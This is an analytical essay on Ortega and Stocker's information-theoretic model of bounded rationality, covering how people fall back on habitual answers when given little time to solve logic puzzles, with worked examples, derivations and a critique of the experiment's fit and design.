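# Ortega and Stocker on human decision-making under limited time

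## The question and the choice rule

Bounded rationality is the study of how people and other decision-makers choose when they lack the time, knowledge or computing power to find the best option. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested a mathematical theory of such choices by giving people a few seconds to solve each of a series of small logic puzzles. Pedro A. Ortega, whose doctorate was in machine learning, was then a postdoctoral researcher in psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. Alan A. Stocker taught in the same department and, according to the university's *Alan Stocker* page, studies how beliefs and expectations shape what people see.

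Ortega and Stocker asked whether a single formula could describe how a person's choices change as the time for thinking shrinks. Their theory describes which mistakes people make when they hurry, as well as the fact that they make more. A person with little time falls back on the choices that experience has made habitual, and moves gradually towards the best choice for the situation as the time increases.

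The standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, does not account for such a drift. A utility is a number for how desirable something is. A rational person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. The time these calculations take does not affect the choice. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, illustrated this difficulty in 1967 with an example reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. A person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

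Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), had already argued that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He replaced the search for the best option with a search for one that is good enough. Someone selling a house can settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer above it. In chess, Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, and found that a player looking only for a clearly good move could examine fewer than 100. But if people stop at the first satisfactory option, their choice depends on the order in which they consider the options, and Simon acknowledged that he had no theory of that order. In place of such a theory, Ortega and Stocker's model uses a probability distribution that represents what the person tends to choose anyway.

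### The free energy and its solution

Let x be the situation, here a particular puzzle, and y a possible choice, here an answer to the puzzle. The model has four parts.

The prior, P(y), is the probability that the person makes choice y before considering the particular puzzle. It comes from experience, so an answer that has often been right has a high prior. The posterior, P(y|x), is the probability of the same choice after the person has deliberated on puzzle x. The utility, Uₓ(y), measures how desirable choice y is to this person when the puzzle is x. Ortega and Stocker inferred the utilities from people's choices.

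The last quantity is β, the inverse temperature, a name that comes from statistical physics. It represents the resources available for deliberation. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe it as an exchange rate between information and utility. They accept that many things can limit a person's deliberation, but make the strong assumption that one number can represent them all. In the puzzle experiment the limiting factor was time, but the formula doesn't include time, so the relation between seconds and β has to be determined from the data. Ortega and Stocker also assume that the decision-maker neither knows nor controls β.

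The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures information as how far, in bits, the posterior probability distribution has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as the posterior puts more weight on choices that the prior makes rare. Becoming certain of a choice takes one bit if its prior was one half, and about 2.3 bits if its prior was one fifth.

The person's choice probabilities are then the ones that maximise a quantity called the free energy:

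F = Σ Q(y|x) Uₓ(y) − (1/β) Σ Q(y|x) log [Q(y|x) / P(y)]

Q(y|x) is any candidate set of choice probabilities, and the sums run over all the choices y. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the KL divergence from the prior, which is divided by β and counts as a penalty. The formula uses the natural logarithm, so a divergence in bits must first be multiplied by about 0.69. The smaller β is, the larger the penalty for each bit of movement away from habit.

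Exactly one distribution maximises F:

P(y|x) = P(y) exp{βUₓ(y)} / Z

The rule multiplies each choice's prior probability, P(y), by exp{βUₓ(y)}, which increases with the choice's utility. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all choices, makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule is exponential because, at the maximum, moving a small amount of probability from one choice to another gains nothing. The utility of a choice minus its own information cost, (1/β) log [P(y|x) / P(y)], must therefore be the same for every choice. Solving that condition for P(y|x) gives the formula.

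When β = 0, the exponential equals one for every choice, so the posterior equals the prior. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the option with the highest utility approaches one, which is the perfectly rational behaviour of expected utility theory. Ortega and Braun (2012) set out the rule in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. They also allow negative values of β, which make the worst option the most likely choice, but Ortega and Stocker used only positive values.

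The formula describes a pattern of choices over many occasions. A person who already knew all the utilities would just pick the highest every time, as one of the anonymous reviewers pointed out in the reports published by NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared. The reviewer concluded that the free energy cannot be a literal account of how anyone makes a single choice, and that seems right. Ortega and Stocker write that people act "as if" their choice probabilities were the best compromise between utility and information cost. It takes a separate explanation to show how someone who does not yet know the utilities could end up with such probabilities, and Ortega and Braun had turned to a model of random search for one.

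### A worked example

Suppose a puzzle has three possible answers, A, B and C. From habit, a person answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, so the prior is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). C is correct and the other two are worth nothing, so the utilities are (0, 0, 1).

At β = 1, the exponential factor is 1 for A and B and about 2.72 for C. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.54, and dividing by their sum, Z = 1.34, gives a posterior of about (0.37, 0.22, 0.40). The person has moved 0.16 bits away from habit and now gives the right answer, C, about 40% of the time instead of 20%.

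Choosing C with certainty would give an expected utility of 1, but it would require 2.3 bits of information. At this value of β, that information subtracts 1.61 units of utility, leaving a free energy of −0.61. Staying with the prior requires no information and gives a free energy of 0.20. The posterior gives the highest free energy of the three, about 0.30.

With more resources, at β = 3, the factor for C is about 20 and the posterior becomes roughly (0.10, 0.06, 0.83). The posterior now diverges from the prior by 1.34 bits, more than eight times as much as before, but each bit is penalized only a third as heavily.

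Two features of the example matter for any test of the rule. First, habit can outweigh utility. The worthless answer A remains the most likely choice while β is below about 0.92. Second, because A and B have the same utility, their probabilities stay in the ratio of five to three at every value of β, so errors follow the prior even when they have become rare.

### The same rule as Bayesian inference

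Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising beliefs. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Ortega and Stocker point out that their choice rule has the same form. The hypotheses are the possible choices, the evidence is the puzzle, and exp{βUₓ(y)} takes the place of the likelihood.

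In the example, the puzzle acts at β = 1 like evidence that is 2.7 times as probable if C is the right choice as it is if A or B is, and at β = 3 like evidence that is 20 times as probable. More time therefore has the same effect as stronger evidence, and a rushed person resembles someone who has seen the puzzle poorly and relies on expectation. Models of perception, Stocker's own field, often combine expectation and evidence in the same way. In this model, however, the likelihood comes from the person's preferences and resources, whereas in ordinary inference it describes how the world produces evidence.

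### How the softmax rule differs

Many models of imperfect choice use a simpler formula, the softmax rule:

P(y|x) = exp{βUₓ(y)} / Z

where Z is now the sum of the exponentials alone. It is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, and economists use it under the name of the logit rule. As Ortega and colleagues recount, Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that such choices arise when a person picks the highest utility but random noise of a certain kind disturbs the utilities.

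Ortega and Stocker's rule reduces to the softmax rule when every choice has the same prior, because a constant prior cancels out. Both rules predict the same choices for a person with unlimited resources. If the person has no time to think, the softmax rule predicts a uniform guess among the options, while Ortega and Stocker's rule predicts the habitual choice.

| β | With the prior (A, B, C) | Bits moved from the prior | Softmax (A, B, C) |
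|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.06, 0.83 | 1.34 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 |
| very large | 0, 0, 1 | 2.32 | 0, 0, 1 |

Some rows add up to 0.99 because of rounding. Under the softmax rule, C is the most likely choice for any β above zero, and A and B are always equally likely.

If the utilities are unknown, an experimenter cannot distinguish the softmax rule from the rule with a prior by observing choices at a single time limit. The softmax rule can reproduce any set of nonzero choice probabilities if the experimenter is free to pick the utilities, so a habit can be mistaken for a preference. In the example, the softmax rule fits the choices at β = 1 perfectly if A has nearly as high a utility as C. The two rules make different predictions when the time limit changes. With those same utilities and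 three times the β, the softmax rule gives about (0.40, 0.09, 0.51), so A becomes slightly more popular with extra time. Under the rule with a prior, A falls to 0.10. No other value of β makes the softmax rule fit, because any increase large enough to bring C to 0.83 also makes the probability of B negligible relative to that of A. A test of the theory therefore has to vary the time limit while holding the prior and the utilities fixed, so that only β changes.

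### The certainty-equivalent and regret

Substituting the posterior back into the free energy F gives its maximum value, (1/β) log Z. This is the certainty-equivalent of the choice problem, the utility a single sure option would need to be worth as much to the person as choosing from the whole set of options with limited resources. Ortega and Stocker describe it as the net worth of the puzzle before the person has chosen.

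In the example, the three answers are worth more to a person who has more time to tell them apart. Their value starts at 0.20, the average utility of answering from habit, when β is close to zero. It rises to about 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 3, and it approaches 1, the utility of the best answer, as β grows without limit.

The certainty-equivalent also serves as a dividing line. Write U* for it, and the choice rule becomes

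log [P(y|x) / P(y)] = −β [U* − Uₓ(y)]

The left side is the change in a choice's log-probability from prior to posterior. A choice gains probability if its utility is above U* and loses probability if it is below. β sets how strongly the difference from U* affects this change. At β = 1, answer C has a utility 0.70 above U*, and its probability roughly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40. Answers A and B are 0.30 below U*, and each loses about a quarter of its probability.

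Ortega and Stocker call the difference U* − Uₓ(y) the regret of the choice and connect it with regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982 as an alternative to expected utility theory (Bleichrodt and Wakker, 2015, *Regret theory*). In regret theory, people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with what they would have had if they had chosen differently. Ortega and Stocker's regret is also a comparison, but with a value that belongs to the whole choice problem, and it is negative for a good choice such as C. Their equation is the choice rule rearranged, so it adds no new predictions, but it helps interpret the utilities that they inferred from people's choices. Once they had set the reference value to zero, a positive utility meant that the puzzle made an answer more likely than habit alone would have, and a negative utility meant that the puzzle made it less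 likely.

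## Why a resource-limited agent would choose this way

The free energy measures the effort of deliberation as a KL divergence, although there are many other ways to measure how far a person has moved from habit. Ortega argued for this measure with Daniel Braun, a colleague at Cambridge, and later with others. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun based the argument on physics. If a gas particle can be anywhere in a box, pushing in a piston until the box has only a fraction p of its original volume narrows down where the particle is. At a constant temperature, this takes work proportional to log(1/p), so halving the volume takes the same work however small the box already is.

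In 2012 Ortega and Braun extended the example to a coin, a door and a train, each with two possible positions. Putting any of them into a particular position settles the same number of bits, but a train takes far more work per bit than a coin. In the choice rule, 1/β is this work per bit. But the physical minimum is tiny compared with the energy a brain uses, so it can't explain why people make mistakes in a hurry. To explain those mistakes, the theory must include a model of how people look for an answer.

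### The cost of a search

Ortega and colleagues wrote mainly with artificial agents in mind. They considered an agent that has too many options to examine and no structure to narrow them down. The agent draws options at random until it hits a target. If each draw hits with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average, so finding a target that makes up an eighth of the options takes eight draws on average.

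They required the cost of a search to vary continuously with p and depend on nothing else, to be higher for rarer targets, and to add up when the search proceeds in stages. Suppose the agent narrows eight options down to four, and then the four down to one. The probability of a hit is 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, and 1/8 in a search that does both at once. The costs must therefore satisfy f(1/8) = f(1/2) + f(1/4), and more generally

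f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

Only a logarithm turns products into sums in this way, so the cost must be (1/β) log(1/p) for some positive number β. The two stages cost one bit and two bits, so the whole search costs three bits.

The requirement that costs add up is the doubtful one, because numbers of draws don't add up in this way. The two stages take 2 + 4 = 6 draws on average, while the direct search takes 8. If every draw takes a second, the time spent is proportional to the number of draws, but the theory's cost is proportional only to the logarithm of that number. The cost in the free energy is the information needed to specify the target, not the time needed to find it.

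A person with limited time ends up with probabilities for several choices instead of a single target, so the derivation needs another step. Ortega and colleagues split the total cost of moving from the prior to the posterior into the average cost of settling on each option and the KL divergence divided by β. They define an option's utility as a constant minus the cost of settling on it, so minimising the total cost is the same as maximising the free energy.

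This makes an option more desirable the more easily the search settles on it. It is a neat way to derive the formula, but it doesn't show that someone whose preferences have another source would trade them off against bits at a fixed rate.

### Rejection sampling

Ortega and colleagues also give a procedure, rejection sampling, whose results follow the choice rule exactly:

1. Draw a candidate from the prior, so that habitual choices come up most often.
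2. Accept it with probability exp{β(U − U_max)}, where U is the candidate's utility and U_max is the highest utility of any option.
3. After a rejection, go back to the first step.

The agent always accepts the best option. It accepts other options less often the worse they are, and a higher β makes it reject them more often. The probability that a draw produces option y and the agent accepts it is P(y) exp{β(Uₓ(y) − U_max)}. Dividing by the sum of these products over all the options gives the choice rule, because the factor exp{−βU_max} appears in every product and cancels.

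In the example with three answers, the prior for A, B and C was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and only C was worth anything. A person using this procedure always accepts C and accepts A or B with probability e^−β, which is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3. Each draw therefore ends the search with probability 0.2 + 0.8e^−β. The expected number of draws is one divided by this probability, which gives 1 at β = 0, about 2.0 at β = 1 and about 4.2 at β = 3. The expected number never exceeds 5, since C comes up in one draw out of five. A single search can take longer than the average, and at β = 3 a person needs 11 draws to have a 95% chance of accepting an answer.

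These counts agree with the cost formula. At β = 1, the cost is 1 for settling on A or B and 0 for settling on C, which averages 0.595 under the posterior. The KL divergence adds 0.109 nats (0.16 bits in the earlier table). The total is about 0.70, the natural logarithm of the expected number of draws, 2.02.

The number of options does not affect how many draws the search takes. If answer A were split into a thousand equally worthless variants that shared its prior of 0.5, the search would take just as many. This matters for artificial agents, and Ortega and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulation with a million options. The procedure also fills the gap that Simon acknowledged in his account of people who stop at the first satisfactory option. The prior supplies the order in which options come up, and chance partly determines whether an option is good enough.

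Rejection sampling has a serious weakness as a description of a person deciding under time pressure, because the person has to know β to apply the acceptance probability. Ortega and colleagues list control over β as an advantage, since an agent can make its search easier by lowering it, but Ortega and Stocker assume that people neither know nor control β. The procedure also requires a target at least as high as the best utility, and setting the target too high lengthens the search. At β = 1, raising the target from 1 to 2 increases the number of draws from 2.0 to 5.5. Rejection sampling proves that an agent can follow the choice rule without examining every option, but it doesn't explain what happens when time runs out.

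### Interrupted deliberation

An agent could deal with its limits by meta-reasoning, which means reasoning about the resources its own reasoning uses. It would then look for the option with the highest utility after subtracting a penalty for the resources needed to evaluate that option. Ortega and colleagues object that this difference is just another utility, so the agent faces another problem of perfect optimisation. Solving that problem also uses resources, and accounting for them creates a third problem, and so on without end. Each new problem is typically harder than the one before.

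The regress is a good argument against using meta-reasoning to define limited rationality, but it doesn't show that people never use meta-reasoning. Ortega and colleagues accept that they may. Someone who has learned that guessing works best under a very short deadline can apply that lesson with little further thought. Experiments can test whether people do adapt in this way, including later ones in which participants knew the deadline.

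Ortega and colleagues propose interruption instead of meta-reasoning. The agent looks for the best option without considering the resources it uses, runs out of them at a moment it can't foresee, and has to commit to whatever it has found. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, point out that the agent would seem to an outside observer to be deliberately maximising the free energy, even though it was only pursuing utility. They also prove that maximising the free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent, who subtracts costs from the agent's utilities but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with those costs. The same choices are therefore consistent with several accounts of what the agent is doing, and we can't tell which is right from a good fit to the formula.

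Ortega and Braun illustrated interruption with a person who draws numbered balls from an urn and remembers the highest number so far. They are inconsistent about when the person stops, saying in one place that the search continues until resources run out and in another that it ends when a further draw no longer seems worth the effort. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws in their example is 35. A person who stops because another draw isn't worth the effort is weighing the effort of the search, which the theory was supposed to rule out.

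With the three answers, the version in which resources run out produces the choice rule. Suppose a person draws answers from the prior, keeps the best one so far, and sticks with the earlier of two equally good answers. The probability of having found C is 20% after one draw, 36% after two and 59% after four. If C hasn't come up, the person holds A or B with probabilities in the usual ratio of five to three. The choice rule gives the same probabilities at β = 0, 0.8 and 1.8, though the person doesn't need to know anything about β.

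Interruption thus gives a reason why people return to habit under time pressure, because they have to report something close to the first candidate that came to mind. The theory also predicts that β rises with time while the utilities stay constant, but an interrupted search doesn't keep them quite constant. Suppose B is better than A but worse than C. On a scale where A has a utility of 0 and C has a utility of 1, the utility of B that best explains the person's choices is 0.75 after two draws, 0.70 after four and 0.68 after eight. The drift is small and an experiment could easily miss it, but constant utilities are still an additional assumption that doesn't follow from interruption alone.

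### How β should grow with time

Ortega and Stocker found that β rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time limit. The following derivation, which is not in their papers, tests whether random search would lead to such a relation. Let p be the prior probability of the best option, and let that option be worth 1 and all the others nothing. Rejection sampling then takes N = 1/[p + (1 − p)e^−β] draws on average. Solving for β gives

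β = log N + log(1 − p) − log(1 − pN)

If the best option is rare and N is far below its ceiling of 1/p, the last two terms are close to zero and β is approximately log N. If draws also come at a steady rate, β grows with the logarithm of time, and each doubling of time adds about 0.7 to β. As N approaches the ceiling, the last term makes β grow without limit, and the logarithmic relation no longer holds.

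For a person who keeps the best answer so far and has to stop after m draws, the corresponding formula is

β = log{[(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − p)^−m − 1]}

The number of draws has no upper limit in this case. β at first grows like the logarithm of m if the best option is rare, but after many draws it grows in proportion to m.

| Draws | β with rejection sampling, p = 1/5 | β with best answer so far, p = 1/5 | β with either method, p = 1/1,000 |
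|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | impossible | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | impossible | 4.9 | 2.8 |

The number of draws is an average for rejection sampling and exact for the other method. Only the last column has equal steps from row to row, which a logarithmic relation requires.

The relation between β and time also depends on how utility varies among the options. In the simulation with a million options, utilities ranged smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of being all or nothing, and the number of draws was roughly proportional to β, so β would grow roughly in proportion to time. Ortega and Braun report the same for models in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If the agent can examine many candidates at once, as rejection sampling allows, decision time no longer depends on the number of draws in any simple way.

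The theory therefore predicts that β rises with time, but not the shape of the curve. It is compatible with the logarithmic relation that Ortega and Stocker measured, but also with a straight line. It would be a little surprising if people were drawing complete answers at random, because each puzzle had only eight possible answers and the right one was not rare. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how the theory's information costs relate to time and memory, the usual measures of computation.

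### Other ways to count the cost

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations that Reduce Uncertainty*, rebuilt the theory without requiring costs to be additive. They start with a small step of deliberation that moves some probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. This is the reverse of a transfer studied in welfare economics, in which a richer person gives money to a poorer one, making incomes more equal. If the prior is uneven, the step moves probability towards options that have already gained more relative to the prior.

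Any quantity that increases with every such step counts as a measure of the resources a decision uses. There are many such measures, but only the KL divergence, up to a constant factor, adds up over the stages of a decision. For a large class of the others, Gottwald and Braun proved that making a decision in one go uses at least as many resources as making it in stages.

One measure in that class squares each posterior probability, divides it by the prior, adds up the results and subtracts one. When a search ends in certainty, this equals the expected number of random draws after the first. For finding one option among eight directly, the measure is 7. If the agent can tell which half of the options contains the target, it can halve them three times. The measure is then 1 per stage, or 3 in total, the same number as the three bits of the KL divergence. Gottwald and Braun suggest that the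 KL divergence may be the part of the resource use that no cleverer strategy can remove. They have not proved this in general, and they leave open when a measure of resource use can be written as a KL divergence plus a remainder.

Their approach also treats utility and probability as separate from the start, rather than defining utility through search. The agent maximises its expected utility subject to a limit on the resources it uses to decide. If the KL divergence measures those resources, this leads to the free energy and the familiar choice rule.

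Only some of the predictions depend on using the KL divergence. Every measure in the family is lowest at the prior, so an agent without resources always falls back on habit. The exponential form, however, is specific to the KL divergence. Under the squared measure, choice probabilities change linearly with β. In the three-answer example, the probability of C would be 0.2 + 0.08β, which reaches 1 at β = 10, whereas under the exponential rule it approaches 1 but never reaches it. An experiment in which hurried people return to their habits therefore supports the whole family of theories. Singling out the KL divergence requires evidence about the shape of the change.

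Gottwald and Braun also proved that, when choices follow the exponential rule, raising β raises every other measure of deliberation in the family. A person with a higher β has therefore deliberated more by any of these measures, although how much more depends on the measure.

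## The puzzle experiment and the model's fit

Ortega and Stocker used logic puzzles that look like patterns of black and white circles to test the choice rule on people. They needed a problem that takes a few seconds of thought, has a known correct answer, and encourages a habit, meaning an answer that is often right but may be wrong for the puzzle on the screen.

### The puzzles

Six patches surround a central pattern of three circles. Each patch has a black or white circle in two of the three positions. The subject sets the three central circles to black or white so that every patch matches the centre in at least one position. Exactly one of the eight possible answers solves the puzzle.

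Each puzzle is a logical formula in disguise. Let a, b and c mean that the first, second and third central circles are black. A patch with a black circle in the first position and a white one in the second then stands for "a or not b". The following formula has the same form as the puzzles, though it is not one that the subjects saw:

(a or b)(a or not b)(not a or b)(not a or c)(b or c)(a or c)

All six brackets must be true. The first two force a to be true because one of them depends on a whatever the second colour is. The third bracket then forces b and the fourth forces c, so the only solution is three black circles. A quick check can easily mislead because four of the seven wrong answers match five of the six patches.

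Ortega and Stocker used five puzzles and trained their subjects on four of them. One trained puzzle made up 9 of every 19 test trials, and the other three made up 3 each. The remaining trial was a control puzzle the subjects had not practised, which was the most common puzzle with black and white swapped. The six patches changed places at random from trial to trial, so a subject could not recognise a puzzle from a single fixed picture.

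The 30 subjects lived in the United States and took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half saw the experiment with all the colours inverted. Each subject received $10 for a session of 50 to 130 minutes. The session had 90 training trials of 10 seconds, followed by 285 test trials of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. The trials came in blocks, and anyone who failed more than six trials in a block had to repeat that block.

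### The hidden time limit

Subjects did not know how long a test trial would last. The puzzle stayed on the screen throughout, and subjects could change their answer until time ran out, so the design resembles the interrupted deliberation that Ortega and colleagues describe. If subjects had known that a trial would last only 1.25 seconds, they could have chosen to fall back on habit, rather than doing so because they were interrupted.

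Subjects did get some information about the time limit, however, because a visual cue appeared one second before the end of each trial. In the shortest trials, it appeared after 0.25 seconds. One reviewer of Ortega and Stocker's paper doubted that subjects could take in the puzzle by then, and suggested that the cue made them stop thinking and guess. Subjects who had seen no cue after 1.6 seconds could also work out that the trial would last five seconds. Ortega and Stocker assumed that the cue had no significant effect on choices, but they report no test of that assumption.

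### Fitting the model

For each subject, Ortega and Stocker counted how often each answer followed each puzzle at each duration, and added one to every count. They used each answer's share of the total as the prior. They then fitted one utility for each answer to each puzzle, which stayed the same at every duration, and one β for each duration, which was the same for every puzzle, so only β could account for the effect of time.

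They measured the error of the fit as the average KL divergence between the observed choice frequencies and the model's probabilities, and reduced it by gradient descent. This method starts with rough values, works out which way to change each one to lower the error, takes a small step and repeats. For the utility of answer y to puzzle x, the slope of the error J is

∂J/∂Uₓ(y) = Σ P(x,r) β(r) [Q(y|x,r) − P(y|x,r)]

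The sum is over the durations r. Q is the model's probability, and P is the observed frequency. If the model predicts an answer too rarely, the slope is negative and the next step raises that answer's utility.

The data cannot determine the scale or the offset of the utilities. Doubling every utility and halving every β leaves their products unchanged, and a constant added to all the utilities for one puzzle cancels out of the choice rule. Ortega and Stocker therefore set β to one at a reference duration and set each puzzle's certainty-equivalent at that duration to zero. They give the reference duration as one second, but no test trial was that short, so they presumably meant 1.25 seconds.

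In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) proved that only the scale and offset of the utilities are arbitrary if one can also observe what people choose with no time to think. The ratio of β at two durations is therefore meaningful, even though a single value, such as a β of 2, is not.

### The results

The model's average error was 0.0347 ± 0.0024 bits, where the second figure appears to be a standard error across subjects. Describing a coin as fair when it lands heads 61% of the time gives an error of about this size. The softmax rule's average error was 0.0498 ± 0.0032 bits, about the same as for a coin that lands heads 63% of the time. Ortega and Stocker report that the difference is statistically significant.

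β rose with the time limit, roughly in line with its logarithm. Because each duration was twice the one before, this means that β increased by about the same amount from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds as from 2.5 to 5.

For each trained puzzle, the correct answer had the highest utility. The solution to the most common puzzle had a particularly low utility on puzzles where it was wrong, so subjects were learning when to avoid their habitual answer as well as when to give it. For the control puzzle, the utilities differed less between answers and varied from one subject to another.

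The prior was close to the true frequencies of the solutions, with slightly more weight on the most common solution and on an answer with all three circles the same colour. The results for the two versions of the experiment were mirror images, so a general preference for black or white does not explain them.

Ortega and Stocker also calculated how performance would change if β kept growing. Expected utility and the percentage of correct answers both rose more and more slowly as β increased, and β grew more slowly than time, so each extra second improved performance less than the one before. For the average subject, accuracy approached 95.68% instead of 100%, presumably because a few subjects' utility for some puzzle was highest for a wrong answer.

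They tracked the mutual information between puzzle and choice as well, which is the average number of bits about the puzzle that the choice reflects. It approached 1.783 bits for the average subject, just under a ceiling of 1.792. That ceiling comes from the mix of puzzles. Without the control, one puzzle appears half the time and three appear a sixth of the time each, so identifying the puzzle takes

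½ × log₂ 2 + 3 × ⅙ × log₂ 6 ≈ 1.792 bits

Eight equally common puzzles with different solutions would have raised the maximum to three bits. The figure therefore measures how much information the task could require, and people may well be able to handle more.

### How much the prior adds

The comparison with softmax is the main evidence that people return to a prior, but the model with a prior is more flexible. Once conventions fix the scale and offset, both models have 37 adjustable numbers: seven utilities for each of the five puzzles and two values of β. The prior adds seven more, because its eight probabilities must add up to one. A reviewer of Ortega and Stocker's paper asked for a correction.

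The authors' reply evidently used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), because another reviewer mentions that it favoured the model with a prior in 21 of the 30 subjects. A model's AIC is −2 times the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices, plus 2 for every parameter, and a lower AIC is better.

This result is a little surprising given the published averages. The prior lowers the error by 0.0151 bits per choice, or 4.3 bits over 285 choices. That improves the AIC by about 6 points, but the seven extra parameters add a penalty of 14, so the softmax rule would have the better AIC for a typical subject. This calculation is rough, because the published errors include the added counts and Ortega and Stocker may have counted the parameters differently. But the prior's advantage is evidently small enough for such details to matter.

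The AIC is also a lenient test. According to *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, it tends to select overly complex models, while the main alternative, the Bayesian information criterion, tends to select overly simple ones. The Bayesian criterion would impose a penalty of about 40 points for the seven parameters. But Ortega and Stocker did not tune the prior to reduce the error, so the prior gives the model less freedom than seven fitted parameters would, and both penalties are probably too large.

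A more basic difficulty is that the prior comes from the same test choices it helps to explain. Someone with no habits who solved every puzzle by reasoning would still give the most common solution in 9 of 19 trials, which would count as a strong prior under this method. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead take the prior from choices people make with no time to deliberate, but Ortega and Stocker had no such trials. A later reaching experiment, *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, manipulated the prior directly by changing how often each target appeared.

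Despite this circularity, the model with a prior could still have fitted worse. If people followed the softmax rule, hurried subjects would spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers, and a prior that favoured the common solution would generally worsen the fit. The better fit is therefore some evidence that hurried subjects leaned towards common answers, though it doesn't show that they had the exact prior that Ortega and Stocker calculated.

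### Three durations and no prediction

A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so with three durations only one comparison is left to test the logarithmic relation. The data count against β rising in proportion to time, which would have made the second increase twice the first, but they can't distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten out.

Several reviewers of Ortega and Stocker's paper made a similar complaint about the performance curves. Each curve passes through three observed points, and the rest of the curve, including everything beyond five seconds, comes from the formula. Under the formula, expected utility never falls as β grows, because the slope of the curve equals the variance of the utilities under the current choice probabilities, and a variance can't be negative.

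The reviewers also asked whether the model could predict choices that were not used to fit it. The paper does not test this, although the data would have allowed a demanding test. Ortega and Stocker could have estimated the prior and the utilities from the 1.25-second and 5-second trials, then tried to match the 35 independent choice frequencies in the 2.5-second trials by adjusting only β.

A good fit also doesn't show that the fitted parameter values are right, because very different combinations of parameters can sometimes explain the same choices, as *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task* points out. Researchers usually check for this problem by simulating choices from known parameters and seeing whether the fitting method recovers them. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* reports this check and a second one, in which the models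 were fitted to 66% of the data and tested on the rest. Ortega and Stocker report neither check.

### Who finished the experiment

One reviewer of Ortega and Stocker's paper wrote that their reply mentioned a dropout rate of 80%, but the paper itself gives no dropout rate. If the figure is right and the 30 subjects are the fifth who remained, 150 people started the experiment, although the reviewer put the total at 120. The reviewer suspected that the procedure had selected subjects who suited the model.

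The rule about repeating blocks probably caused some selection. To pass a test block, a subject had to get at least 13 of the 19 trials right, while someone who always gave the most common solution would have got 9. Everyone who finished must therefore have known several of the trained solutions, so it is not surprising that their utilities peaked at those solutions. If Ortega and Stocker discarded failed attempts, the rule may also have removed the blocks in which people relied most on habit.

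But this selection alone would not make the remaining subjects move towards common answers when they had less time. The dropouts cast more doubt on whether the results apply to people in general than on the pattern among those who stayed.

### The control puzzle

Ortega and Stocker conclude from the flat utilities for the control puzzle that people learn utilities from experience. Their subjects had not learned its solution, even though they only had to swap the colours in the puzzle they knew best. The evidence is weak because each subject saw the control puzzle only 15 times, or about five times at each duration if the durations were balanced. The fitting method added one count to each of the eight answers, so the artificial counts outnumbered the real ones.

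| Puzzle | Test trials per subject | Trials at each duration, if balanced | Estimated accuracy of a subject who is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 135 | 45 | 87% |
| Each of the other three trained puzzles | 45 | 15 | 70% |
| Control | 15 | 5 | 46% |

The added counts also make success and failure harder to tell apart. If a subject solved the control puzzle every time and never gave that answer to another puzzle, the estimated probability of the answer would be 6.2 times its prior. If the subject never gave the answer, the ratio would still be 2.1. Consistent success would still have been noticeable, particularly in an average over 15 subjects. The flat utilities are therefore reasonable evidence that most subjects did not reliably solve the puzzle, but they can't show whether some solved it occasionally.

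Ortega and Stocker suggest that subjects had learned visual features that indicated the trained solutions. They argue that linking a trained puzzle to its solution takes less than two bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary puzzle of this kind takes 72. The figure of 72 seems to be a mistake, because there are only 12 possible patches and a list of six takes at most 6 × log₂ 12, or about 21.5 bits. The gap is still large, and their suggestion is plausible.

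The control puzzle also shows that the fitted utilities measure more than desire. Subjects presumably wanted to solve it as much as any other puzzle, so its flat utilities must reflect what they had failed to learn. If every correct answer had a utility of one, every wrong answer had a utility of zero, and β depended only on time, the probability of the control solution relative to the wrong answers would have grown as quickly as that of any trained solution. The model fits the control puzzle only because each puzzle has its own freely fitted utilities, and it does not explain where those utilities come from.

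## Rival explanations and later experiments

People under time pressure could shift towards common answers without trading utility against information. Reviewers of Ortega and Stocker's paper suggested two simpler explanations, recall and guessing.

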